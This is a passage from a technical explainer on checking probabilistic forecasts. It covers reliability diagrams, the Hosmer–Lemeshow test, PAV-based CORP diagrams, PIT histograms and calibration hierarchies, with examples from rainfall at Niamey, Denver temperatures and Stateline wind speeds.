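Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding a vertical bar for each bin to show the effect of chance. A computer generates outcomes as if the forecasts were reliable, so that each 70% forecast has a 70% chance of rain, and calculates the observed frequency in each bin. It repeats this many times, and a 90% consistency bar covers the middle 90% of the results. For ten forecasts of 70%, the bar runs from 50% to 90%. The technique works with any set of bins, but the evaluator still has to choose them.

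A single point outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration. If each of ten independent points has a 10% chance of falling outside its bar, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have at least one point outside in 65% of diagrams.

A consistency band is the continuous version of these bars, drawn around the diagonal to cover the results expected from calibrated forecasts. A confidence band lies around the estimated curve instead and covers the true frequencies that are compatible with the results. To calculate a confidence band, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities rather than the stated ones.

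Suppose five of the ten days with a 70% forecast were wet. The point at 50% is on the edge of the consistency bar, so chance could explain the gap. The corresponding 90% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 80%. It includes both 70% and 30%, so these ten days are compatible with perfect calibration and also with an error of 40 points.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Some evaluators prefer a single verdict on the whole diagram. Hosmer and Lemeshow published a popular test in 1980, originally to check how well a logistic regression fits its data. The evaluator divides the forecasts into groups, usually ten of equal size, and calculates

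H = Σ (O_k − n_k p_k)² / [n_k p_k(1 − p_k)],

where group k has n_k forecasts with an average of p_k, and the event happened O_k times. Each term is the squared difference between the observed and expected number of events, divided by the variance that chance would produce. For calibrated forecasts a term averages about 1. The evaluator compares H with a chi-squared distribution and rejects calibration if such a large value would be rare for calibrated forecasts.

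Because H is a sum over groups, it changes with the grouping. For the six invented forecasts it is 1.4 with nine bins, 7.5 with ten and 2.8 with eleven. Six forecasts are far too few for a real test, but Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the test has the same instability as binned diagrams in general.

Failing to reject calibration in a small sample is weak evidence that the forecasts are calibrated. With a single group of ten 70% forecasts and the usual 5% significance level, at which H must exceed 3.84, the evaluator rejects calibration only if four or fewer days are wet, or if all ten are. If the true frequency of rain on such days is 50%, this happens 38% of the time, so the evaluator misses the 20-point error 62% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the same test would detect the error about 99% of the time.

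Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 forecasts of 70%, the test rejects calibration if the observed frequency is 69%, although an error of one percentage point would rarely matter to users. A low H is not evidence of resolution at any sample size.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the outcomes determine the bins. They require only that the estimated frequency of rain never falls as the stated probability rises. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds the frequencies that best fit the outcomes under this condition.

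The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and treats each one as its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. If a group violates the condition by having a higher frequency than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged group its overall frequency. It repeats this until no violations remain.

Here are eight invented forecasts, four of them followed by rain.

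| Forecast | Rain | Starting frequency | After three merges | Final frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 30% | No | 0 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 40% | Yes | 1 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 60% | No | 0 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 70% | No | 0 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 80% | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It rained after the 20% forecast but not after the 30% one, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a frequency of 1/2. It merges the 40% and 60% forecasts for the same reason, also with a frequency of 1/2. The day after the 70% forecast was dry, so that forecast joins the second group and lowers its frequency to 1/3. This is below the first group's 1/2, so the two groups merge into one with two wet days out of five. The frequencies now rise from 0 to 2/5 to 1, so the algorithm stops. Merging in a different order would give the same result.

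The three final groups are the bins, and nobody had to choose their number or edges. The top and bottom frequencies come from only three forecasts in total, so it would be rash to treat rain as certain the next time the forecast is 90%.

### CORP

The resulting diagram is called CORP because it is consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on PAV. The evaluator plots each PAV frequency against the stated probability and joins the points with straight lines. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that PAV has long been well known as a tool for recalibrating forecasts, but its use for drawing reliability diagrams is recent.

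Each horizontal stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the frequency of the event in that bin. The curve for ENS has one stretch from 17% to 38% at a height of 12.5%, and another from 40% to 81% at 48.1%. This record therefore gives no evidence that an ENS forecast of 80% was a better sign of rain than one of 40%.

CORP also uses the PAV frequencies to divide the score into parts, by Siegert's subtractions. The miscalibration term (MCB) is how much recalibration lowers the score, and the discrimination term (DSC) is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast. Earlier researchers had chosen their own recalibration method and constant forecast. CORP always uses the PAV frequencies as the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate of the record as the constant forecast.

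The eight invented forecasts have a Brier score of 0.25 as issued, the same as a constant forecast of 50%, and 0.15 after recalibration. MCB and DSC are both 0.10. The forecasts contain information, but their miscalibration cancels all of its benefit.

If each distinct forecast were its own group, Murphy's decomposition would give the same eight forecasts a resolution of 0.25, the highest possible. A group of one day is always either 0% or 100% wet, so the groups appear to separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Requiring the frequencies to rise with the forecast probability limits this kind of overfitting.

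Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that MCB and DSC are never negative under any proper scoring rule. This is not generally true of other ways of recalibrating. Under a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, MCB is zero only if the forecasts are calibrated on the record. No other set of bins with rising frequencies would give the recalibrated forecasts a better score. If the observed frequency already rises with each distinct forecast value, MCB and DSC equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

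The curve also converges to the true frequencies as the record grows, provided that those frequencies never fall as the forecast probability rises and that the relationship between forecasts and outcomes stays the same. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts if forecasters use a few fixed values. For continuous forecasts it shrinks with the cube root, so halving the error takes eight times as many forecasts instead of four. In simulations, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning in almost every setting, except that very few bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat.

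Dimitriadis and colleagues consider the rising-frequency condition natural because practitioners routinely dismiss falling frequencies as artefacts. But the condition can hide information. Suppose a forecaster says 20% and 80% equally often but has the labels the wrong way round, so that rain follows 80% of the 20% forecasts and 20% of the 80% forecasts. Murphy's resolution is 0.09, and a user who noticed the mistake could swap the labels. PAV merges all the forecasts into one group at 50%, so DSC is zero. The flat line is still a sign of the problem. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that violations of the condition produce horizontal segments, which indicate a lack of reliability.

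CORP's consistency and confidence bands also require the cases to be independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is doubtful for Niamey, where rain comes in wet and dry spells as atmospheric waves cross the region. If a method misjudges a whole spell, several days of errors have a single cause. The 92 days then contain less information than 92 independent cases, so the bands are likely to be too narrow.

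### The four methods compared

Dimitriadis and colleagues report these CORP terms and Brier scores for Niamey, listed here from the best score to the worst:

| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |
| EMOS | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| EPC | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| ENS | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |

The ECMWF ensemble did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have scored 0.244, the uncertainty term for all four methods. That comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew the season's base rate in advance, but a constant forecast of 50% would also have beaten the ensemble, with a score of exactly 0.25. The ensemble had the second-best discrimination of the four methods, and its forecasts were often sharp, with many at 100%, but its miscalibration raised its score by more than its discrimination lowered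 it.

Recalibrating ENS with PAV would lower its score to 0.200, better than EMOS's 0.232, but only because PAV uses the outcomes of the same days it corrects. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that decomposing the score of a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of what recalibration could achieve. EMOS is a more realistic guide, because its correction used only past data. Its miscalibration was 0.018, compared with 0.066 for ENS, but its discrimination was also lower. It separated wet days from dry ones no better than EPC, which used only the calendar and old rainfall records.

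EMOS and Logistic are almost equally well calibrated, with miscalibration terms of 0.018 and 0.017, so calibration alone gives a user no reason to prefer either. Logistic discriminates better, with a discrimination term of 0.056 against 0.030 for EMOS, and this accounts for nearly all of the difference in their Brier scores. Logistic improved the Brier score by 16% and EMOS by 5%, relative to a constant forecast of the base rate.

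Dimitriadis and colleagues also show this difference in a version of the diagram with a histogram of the original forecasts along the top and one of the recalibrated forecasts down the right-hand side. After recalibration, the Logistic forecasts are clearly more spread out than the EMOS forecasts. This spread reflects how well the forecasts separated wet days from dry ones on that record, whereas the spread of the original forecasts measures only their sharpness.

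One season is a small sample. Logistic's Brier score was 11% lower than EMOS's in 2016, but only about 3% lower over the seven seasons from 2011 to 2017. The broader finding has more support. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa*, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) describe simple logistic models as better than both climatology and weather models at forecasting whether it will rain during the West African summer monsoon. In *Data-driven one-day probabilistic forecasts of precipitation occurrence and amount*, a neural network that uses the full map of the region clearly outperforms all the other approaches in the paper.

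### Testing whether the terms differ

A difference such as that between 0.056 and 0.030 could be partly due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) develops tests of whether two forecasters have equal miscalibration and whether they have equal discrimination. Earlier tests compared only the overall scores.

They do not use PAV, because it tends to overfit and its statistical behaviour in time series is still unclear. Instead they recalibrate with a straight line,

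recalibrated forecast = a + b × stated forecast,

and choose a and b to give the best score on the record. If the forecasts are calibrated, the true values are a = 0 and b = 1. MCB and DSC follow from the same subtractions as before and are still never negative. The tests allow for dependence between neighbouring cases, which the CORP bands do not. In exchange, a straight line can miss miscalibration that follows a curve, although the evaluator can add curved terms to the formula.

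The usual normal approximation fails when two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, because their estimated miscalibration terms cannot fall below the true value of zero. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore combine separate tests for the zero and positive cases, which makes the combined test conservative. In simulations with 500 forecasts per record, the tests for average values rejected true hypotheses no more often than intended. When two forecasters differed in only one term, the test for that term detected the difference more often than a test of the overall scores.

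They applied the tests to two surveys that predict American inflation a year ahead, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. Each forecast is a single number, scored by squared error, and the data cover 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had the better average score, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.284). Calibration was similar in the two surveys, but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better (p = 0.037), and the consumers' was not significantly different from zero. The data end before the high inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result may not apply to such periods.

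Their other application is to Value-at-Risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on a stated share of days, here 1%. They compared several models on 3,617 trading days of a major American stock-index future. The simplest model, historical simulation, sets the threshold from the previous 250 days of returns. A more complex model, HAR, also uses price movements within each day.

| Model | Days beyond the 1% threshold | Calibration tests passed at the 5% level | Improvement on a constant threshold |
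|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 4 of 7 | 8% |
| HAR | 2.3% | 0 of 7 | 28% |

HAR failed every calibration test but scored much better than historical simulation, because its thresholds responded to changes in risk. Historical simulation was better calibrated but slow to react when a crisis began. Dimitriadis and Puke see a potentially serious flaw in banking regulation, because the international Basel rules rely on calibration tests and could force a bank to abandon the more informative model for the less informative one.

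## Four simulated forecasters who all pass the same calibration check

Each method for forecasting rain at Niamey gave one probability a day, so an evaluator could check it by grouping days with similar probabilities. A predictive distribution for a quantity such as temperature is harder to check because it gives a probability for every threshold, and a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. Evaluators usually convert each forecast and its outcome into a single number, the PIT value. In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues used a small simulation to show that four very different forecasters can all pass a check based on these values.

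### The PIT value and its histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability that the predictive distribution gave to values at or below the one observed. For a cumulative distribution function F and an outcome y, it is F(y). Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's maximum temperature to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the maximum turns out to be 23. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the PIT value is 0.933, the probability that a normal distribution gives to values at or below that point. An outcome of exactly 20 degrees would have given 0.5.

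If the forecaster always issues the true distribution, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a continuous distribution the proof takes one line. The PIT value is at or below p exactly when the outcome is at or below the p-quantile, F⁻¹(p), and the probability of that is

F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

A tenth of the PIT values should therefore fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This is true whatever the shape of each day's distribution, so an evaluator can put a windy day and a calm day in the same histogram.

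Gneiting and colleagues recommend 10 or 20 bins. A hump in the middle suggests that the distributions are too wide, because outcomes land near their centres too often. A U shape often means that they are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in the tails. A slope suggests bias. If the forecasts are too low, outcomes tend to land in the upper part of the distributions, so the bars rise to the right. Weather forecasters use a similar plot, the rank histogram, for ensembles.

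The histogram also shows the coverage of prediction intervals. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and it contains the outcome when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. With 20 bins, the interval's coverage is the share of PIT values in the middle 18.

Dawid suggested PIT checks in 1984, and Diebold and colleagues popularized the PIT histogram in 1998. Gneiting and colleagues list several later comparisons of economic and financial models that checked whether the predictive distributions had uniform PIT values and how accurate the single-number forecasts were, but did not assess sharpness.

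### The simulation

In each round, the simulation draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, written N(μ, 1). μ represents everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the current state of the atmosphere. The outcomes have a variance of 2, half from μ and half from chance that nobody could foresee.

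| Forecaster | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) every time |
| Unfocused | An equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is 1 or −1 by the toss of a coin |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each with a chance of one third |

Hamill introduced the last forecaster in 2001 to show that a flat histogram does not prove forecasts are ideal. Gneiting and colleagues describe this forecaster as a master who hands each task at random to one of three students, all of whom make mistakes.

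After 10,000 rounds, all four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The other results, with lower scores better, were:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
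| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

Coverage gives no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster. The unfocused forecaster's 50% intervals came closest to the target coverage. But the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were the narrowest. The climatological forecaster's were 41% wider, and the other two forecasters' were 10% to 12% wider. Both proper scores ranked the forecasters in the same order as the widths.

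### Two ways to get a flat histogram

The climatological forecast is correct for someone who does not know μ, because the outcome then follows N(0, 2) and every probability in that distribution matches the long-run frequency. This forecaster is like Ana from the invented city, but forecasts a quantity instead of rain.

The unfocused forecaster never issues the right distribution. When τ is 1, the median of the forecast is half a unit too high, and 69% of outcomes fall below it. When τ is −1, the median is half a unit too low, and 31% fall below it. The two percentages average to 50%, as expected for a calibrated forecaster.

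The errors cancel at every other level too. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), and measure everything from μ. The forecasts for τ = 1 and τ = −1 are

F₊(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]
F₋(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)].

F₋ is F₊ moved one unit to the left, so if x is the p-quantile of F₊, then x − 1 is the p-quantile of F₋. Outcomes fall at or below these two points with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). These probabilities average to F₊(x), which is p.

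For Hamill's forecaster, the cancellation is not quite exact. The intervals of the two students who are half a unit off contain about 86% of outcomes instead of 90%, and those of the student with the larger variance contain about 97%. Across all three students, the intervals contain 89.4%. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the cumulative share of PIT values never differs from its target by more than 0.0032, a difference too small to see in a histogram of 10,000 rounds.

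An evaluator could detect Hamill's forecaster by drawing separate histograms for the wide and narrow forecasts. This would not work for the unfocused forecaster, whose distributions all have the same shape and width.

### Two checks that expose the wrong distributions

Gneiting and colleagues propose another check, the marginal calibration plot, which does not use the pairing of forecasts and outcomes. The evaluator averages the predictive cumulative distributions and, at each threshold, subtracts the fraction of outcomes at or below it. The difference stays near zero at every threshold if the forecasts, on average, match the overall distribution of outcomes.

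In the simulation, the plot stays near zero for the ideal and climatological forecasters but not for the other two, whose average distributions are too spread out. For example, outcomes above 2 occur 7.9% of the time in the long run, but the unfocused forecaster gives them an average probability of 10.3% and Hamill's forecaster gives them 9.8%.

This check is weak on its own. A forecaster who knows μ but gets its sign wrong would issue N(−μ, 1). Positive and negative values of μ are equally common, so these forecasts still average out to N(0, 2) and pass. But their 90% intervals contain only about 54% of outcomes, and Pohle calculates that their means have an average squared error of 5, compared with 2 for a forecaster who always says 0. A PIT histogram would reveal the problem as a deep U shape.

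A threshold reliability diagram does use the pairing. The evaluator chooses a threshold, finds the probability each forecast gives to an outcome at or below that threshold, and draws an ordinary reliability diagram for that event. With a threshold of 0, the event happens about 24% of the time when the unfocused forecaster gives it a probability of 19%, and about 76% of the time when the forecaster gives it 81%. The curve is flatter than the diagonal, which is the pattern for overconfidence. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, by Gneiting and Resin, includes such diagrams for a version of this forecaster with a shift of 1.5 instead of 1, and the curves clearly deviate from the diagonal.

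The climatological forecaster gives the same probability for each threshold every time, for example 50% for outcomes at or below 0 and 92% for those at or below 2. The reliability diagram for each threshold therefore has a single point, which lies on the diagonal in the long run. The forecaster passes the calibration check, so the evaluator has to look at the widths of its forecasts or at its scores to see that they lack sharpness.

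### Probabilistic, marginal and auto-calibration

The checks test different kinds of calibration. For a predictive distribution F and an outcome Y, the definitions are:

probabilistic calibration: P(F(Y) ≤ p) = p for every p
marginal calibration: average of F(y) = P(Y ≤ y) for every y
auto-calibration: P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Probabilistic calibration means that the PIT values are uniform. The simple formula for these values needs continuous distributions, and for others the definition includes a random element. Marginal calibration means that the average forecast matches the overall distribution of outcomes. Auto-calibration means that, among occasions with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

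For yes-or-no events, auto-calibration is calibration in the usual sense, where it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and it is equivalent to probabilistic calibration. Marginal calibration requires only that the average forecast equal the base rate, which is Yates's calibration in the large. Probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration can differ once there are three or more possible outcomes.

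Gneiting and Resin arrange these definitions in a hierarchy. Auto-calibration is at the top and implies all the others. Conditional kinds are in the middle. Threshold calibration, for example, requires the reliability diagram to lie on the diagonal at every threshold, and quantile calibration sets a similar requirement for every quantile. Probabilistic and marginal calibration are at the bottom. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that the distributions are continuous and cover the same range, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent and imply probabilistic and marginal calibration.

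| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Threshold | Auto-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climatological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfocused | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hamill's | Almost | No | No | No |
| Wrong sign | No | Yes | No | No |

The climatological forecaster has even the strongest kind of calibration in this hierarchy. In the 2007 paper, Gneiting and colleagues defined another kind, exceedance calibration, which the climatological forecaster fails and the wrong-sign forecaster passes. But they knew of no obvious way to check it from forecasts and outcomes.

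A forecaster can pass both of the checks at the bottom and still not be auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin prove this with a forecaster who predicts a quantity between 0 and 3. There are three equally common situations, and in each the forecaster assigns probabilities to three bands and treats all values within a band as equally likely.

| Situation | Stated chance of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 | True chance of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 |
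|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The stated and true chances both average one third for each band, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also uniform. For instance, the PIT value is below 0.25 on 25% of occasions in situation A, 10% in B and 40% in C, for an average of 25%. But the stated probabilities are wrong in all three situations. A threshold reliability diagram shows the problem, because a value at or below 1.5 occurs only 55% of the time when the forecaster gives it a 62.5% chance.

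Gneiting and Resin use another example to show that even threshold and quantile calibration together do not guarantee auto-calibration. Testing auto-calibration directly would require many occasions with the same predictive distribution, and real forecasters rarely repeat one. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check when the outcome is a quantity. They describe the conditional kinds of calibration as strong but laborious to check, because each needs numerous reliability diagrams, and the kinds at the bottom of the hierarchy as easy to check but weak. They recommend combining different kinds of checks, so that one can detect miscalibration that another misses.

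### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues drew from their simulation the general principle that one should prefer the sharpest of the calibrated forecasters. They also conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. They stated this "deliberately loosely", because they did not know which kind of calibration it needed. A weaker version is that a sufficiently calibrated forecaster cannot be sharper than the ideal one.

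Marginal calibration is not sufficient. A forecaster could draw a number at random from the climatological distribution each day and predict it with certainty. These forecasts would be marginally calibrated and as sharp as possible, but worthless.

Probabilistic calibration is not sufficient either, and Gneiting and colleagues construct a counterexample. Suppose changeable and settled days alternate. The true distributions G₁ and G₂ are both normal with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.25. The forecaster issues

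changeable days: F₁(x) = ½[G₁(x) + G₂(x/2)]
settled days: F₂(x) = F₁(2x).

The errors cancel as the unfocused forecaster's do. If x is the p-quantile of F₁, then x/2 is the p-quantile of F₂. Outcomes fall at or below these quantiles with probabilities G₁(x) and G₂(x/2), whose average is F₁(x) = p.

| Days | True variance | Forecast variance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable | 1.00 | 0.63 | 81% |
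| Settled | 0.06 | 0.16 | 99% |
| All | 0.53 | 0.39 | 90% |

The PIT histogram is flat, and on average the forecasts are sharper than the true distributions. The extra sharpness does not help users, because their intervals are too narrow on changeable days and too wide on settled ones.

In 2007 Gneiting and colleagues did not know whether a forecaster could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal one. They had ruled it out only for climatological forecasters. The forecaster with three bands meets both calibration conditions and is sharper, with an average forecast variance of 0.71 compared with 0.74 for the true distributions.

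Auto-calibration is sufficient, and the law of total variance shows why. Let I be all the available information, including the forecast, and let G be the true distribution given I, which is what the ideal forecaster issues. Among occasions with the same forecast F,

Var(Y | F) = E[Var(Y | I) | F] + Var(E[Y | I] | F).

If the forecaster is auto-calibrated, outcomes on those occasions follow F, so the left side is the variance of F. The first term on the right is the average variance of G. The last term is the variance of the ideal forecaster's mean among those occasions, which cannot be negative. Averaging over all forecasts gives

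average Var(F) = average Var(G) + average Var(E[Y | I] | F)
≥ average Var(G).

For the climatological forecaster in the simulation, this becomes 2 = 1 + 1. The last term is the variance of μ, and the climatological forecaster, unlike the ideal forecaster, does not use μ.

The result applies only on average. A climatological forecaster for the alternating days would always issue a distribution with a variance of 0.53. That distribution is sharper than the true one on changeable days, but it is so much wider on settled days that it is less sharp on average.

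The proof measures sharpness by variance, and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) expresses reservations about that measure. Tsyplakov's comment *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (2011) proves the principle without using variance. For any proper scoring rule, S(F, F) is the expected penalty for an honest forecaster who believes F. It depends only on the forecast, and for familiar rules it is larger when the distribution is more spread out. If forecasts are auto-calibrated, their average penalty equals the average of S(F, F), so ranking them by score also ranks them by this measure of sharpness. The ideal forecast has the best expected score under every proper rule and is therefore the sharpest.

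Under the CRPS, S(F, F) for a normal distribution is the standard deviation divided by √π. That gives 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one, close to the simulated scores of 0.56 and 0.78.

When forecasts are not auto-calibrated, a sharper forecast can be worse. Pohle adds a forecaster to the simulation who sees μ only through random noise. If the noise has a variance of ½, this forecaster sees m = μ + noise and naively issues N(m, 1). Recalibrating gives N(⅔m, 1.33), which is less sharp but better. The average squared error of the mean falls from 1.50 to 1.33. Both versions have a resolution of 0.67, so the whole improvement comes from removing miscalibration of 0.17. Pohle therefore proposes that forecasters maximise resolution and minimise miscalibration together, which makes sense for any forecast, calibrated or not.

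### Do tests for independent PIT values make sharpness unnecessary?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the simulation had unrealistic features. The computer draws μ independently each round, so past outcomes don't help predict the next one. Economists usually forecast series whose values depend on earlier ones, so they check whether PIT values are independent as well as uniform, a combination that Mitchell and Wallis call complete calibration.

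For example, a temperature forecaster who issues the same climatological distribution every day will have runs of high PIT values during warm spells and low ones during cold spells. The histogram may be flat, but the order of the values shows that the forecaster ignored recent weather. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, also titled *Evaluating density forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis concluded that no separate criterion of sharpness was needed. Gneiting and colleagues did check for dependence when they evaluated real wind speed forecasts, by plotting correlations between PIT values, but such correlations could reveal nothing in their simulation.

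Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, reports results from a more realistic simulation, in which each value depends on the previous two:

y_t = φ₁y_{t−1} + φ₂y_{t−2} + noise.

The noise has a variance of 1, which is also the variance of the ideal forecast. One forecaster uses only the latest value, and another, whose data arrive late, uses only the value before that. Both issue the correct distribution given what they know, so both have flat PIT histograms. Wallis applied a test by Berkowitz that converts PIT values to a normal scale and checks their mean, variance and correlation between neighbours. The table shows how often the test rejected complete calibration at the 5% level in 500 samples of 150 values.

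| Series | φ₁, φ₂ | Latest value: forecast variance | Rejected | Earlier value: forecast variance | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1.5, −0.6 | 1.56 | 100% | 4.52 | 100% |
| Nearly random | 0.15, 0.2 | 1.04 | 17% | 1.02 | 30% |
| Two-step | 0, 0.95 | 10.26 | 99% | 1.00 | 5.6% |
| Oscillating | −0.5, 0.3 | 1.10 | 62% | 1.27 | 97% |

These results support much of the objection. In the two-step series, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, so the forecaster who relies on it issues the climatological distribution every time. The test detected this forecaster in 99% of samples. It usually missed the two forecasters of the nearly random series, but this mattered little because they were almost as sharp as the ideal one.

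However, the test does not measure how much information a forecaster left unused. In the persistent series it rejected both forecasters every time, although one had a forecast variance of 1.56 and the other 4.52. To choose between them, a user would need their scores or interval widths.

Tsyplakov agreed that a series' own history matters for judging forecasts, but argued that independent, uniform PIT values are not enough when other information is available. A forecaster of inflation might use past inflation perfectly but ignore a useful series on wages. The PIT values would still be uniform and independent, because nothing in past inflation could improve the forecasts. The climatological forecaster in the original simulation similarly ignores μ, which is not part of the record of outcomes. Independence is also the wrong requirement for forecasts made several steps ahead, because one surprise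 affects several of the outcomes being forecast, so even ideal forecasts generally have dependent PIT values.

Tsyplakov also gives an artificial example in which the missing information is in the series' own history but the usual tests do not detect it. Each value depends on the one before through a formula that multiplies the earlier value's position in the distribution by a large number and keeps only the fractional part, with a small random error of variance λ added. Successive values are uncorrelated, and each follows N(0, 1), so a forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) passes ordinary PIT tests. Someone who knew the formula could issue a distribution with variance λ. If λ is 0.01, that forecaster's intervals are a tenth as wide. A proper score would show the difference, but only if someone had produced the better forecast to compare.

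Tsyplakov partly agreed with Mitchell and Wallis about sharpness, calling it "somewhat excessive" as a separate criterion. A proper score already combines sharpness with calibration, and perfect auto-calibration, which the principle requires, can be difficult or impossible to achieve. Tsyplakov still thought the principle gave useful insight into what forecasters are trying to do. Both sides accept scores as a way to compare forecasts. The information-based comparisons that Mitchell and Wallis favour are differences in average logarithmic score.

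Wallis's simulation also includes cases where a forecast that fails the PIT check scores better than forecasts that pass it. Wallis combined the two forecasters' distributions by taking the geometric average of their densities and rescaling the result. In the oscillating series, the combined forecasts were too wide and their histogram was visibly humped, while each forecaster's own histogram was flat. In a test based on the logarithmic score, the combined forecasts were significantly worse than the ideal ones in only 25% of samples, compared with 46% for the forecaster who used the latest value and 93% for the one who used the earlier value.

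## Temperature and wind-speed intervals: equal coverage, different widths

Real forecasters can also have similar coverage but very different interval widths, as in records of temperature and wind forecasts. Nobody can check whether a prediction interval is calibrated unless the forecaster states its probability. A forecaster who gives only a range of 70 to 76 degrees for tomorrow's high might be almost certain of it on a settled day and half confident on a changeable one. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested whether weather forecasters could state both the range and its probability.

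### Four forecasters in Denver

Four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, with an average of 26 years' experience, took part. Between August 1972 and March 1973, on each public forecasting shift, they gave intervals for the city's next high and next low temperature, one about 12 hours ahead and the other about 24. Two of them chose the widths of intervals with fixed probabilities of 50% and 75%. The other two assigned probabilities to intervals with fixed widths of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit.

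The two forecasters who chose widths made five judgements for each forecast. They first named the median, the temperature they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. They split the range below the median into two equally likely parts to get the 25th percentile, and split the lower part again to get the 12.5th. They then did the same above the median. The 50% interval ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the 75% interval from the 12.5th to the 87.5th.

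For comparison, Murphy and Winkler calculated climatological intervals from Denver's temperatures in the same month of the previous five years. The forecasters' results come from 132 forecasts:

| Interval | Forecasters' coverage | Forecasters' average width | Climatological average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 6.23°F | 14.83°F |
| 75% | 73.5% | 11.67°F | 24.15°F |

Chance could easily explain both gaps in coverage, because even for perfectly calibrated 50% intervals, the standard deviation of coverage over 132 independent forecasts is about 4 percentage points. The forecasters' intervals were less than half as wide as the climatological ones and appeared more reliable, so the forecasters did not sacrifice calibration for sharpness.

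The overall coverage figures do not show that coverage differed between the two lead times. At 24 hours ahead, the 50% intervals contained only 39.4% of outcomes and the 75% intervals 66.7%. At 12 hours, the figures were about 52% and 80%. The 50% intervals were only slightly wider at 24 hours (6.36 degrees) than at 12 hours (6.11 degrees), so Murphy and Winkler suggest that the forecasters did not allow for the extra uncertainty. With only 66 forecasts at each lead time, chance could explain part of the shortfall.

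The forecasters who chose probabilities were overconfident. They gave their 5-degree intervals an average probability of 60% and their 9-degree intervals 80%, but the temperature fell inside them only 46% and 66% of the time. Even their colleagues' 50% intervals averaged 6.23 degrees wide. It isn't clear whether the format or the people caused the difference, because nobody used both formats.

### Wind speed at Stateline

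Gneiting and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the Oregon-Washington border. Each method produced 5,136 forecasts of hourly average wind speed for May to November 2003, each made two hours ahead.

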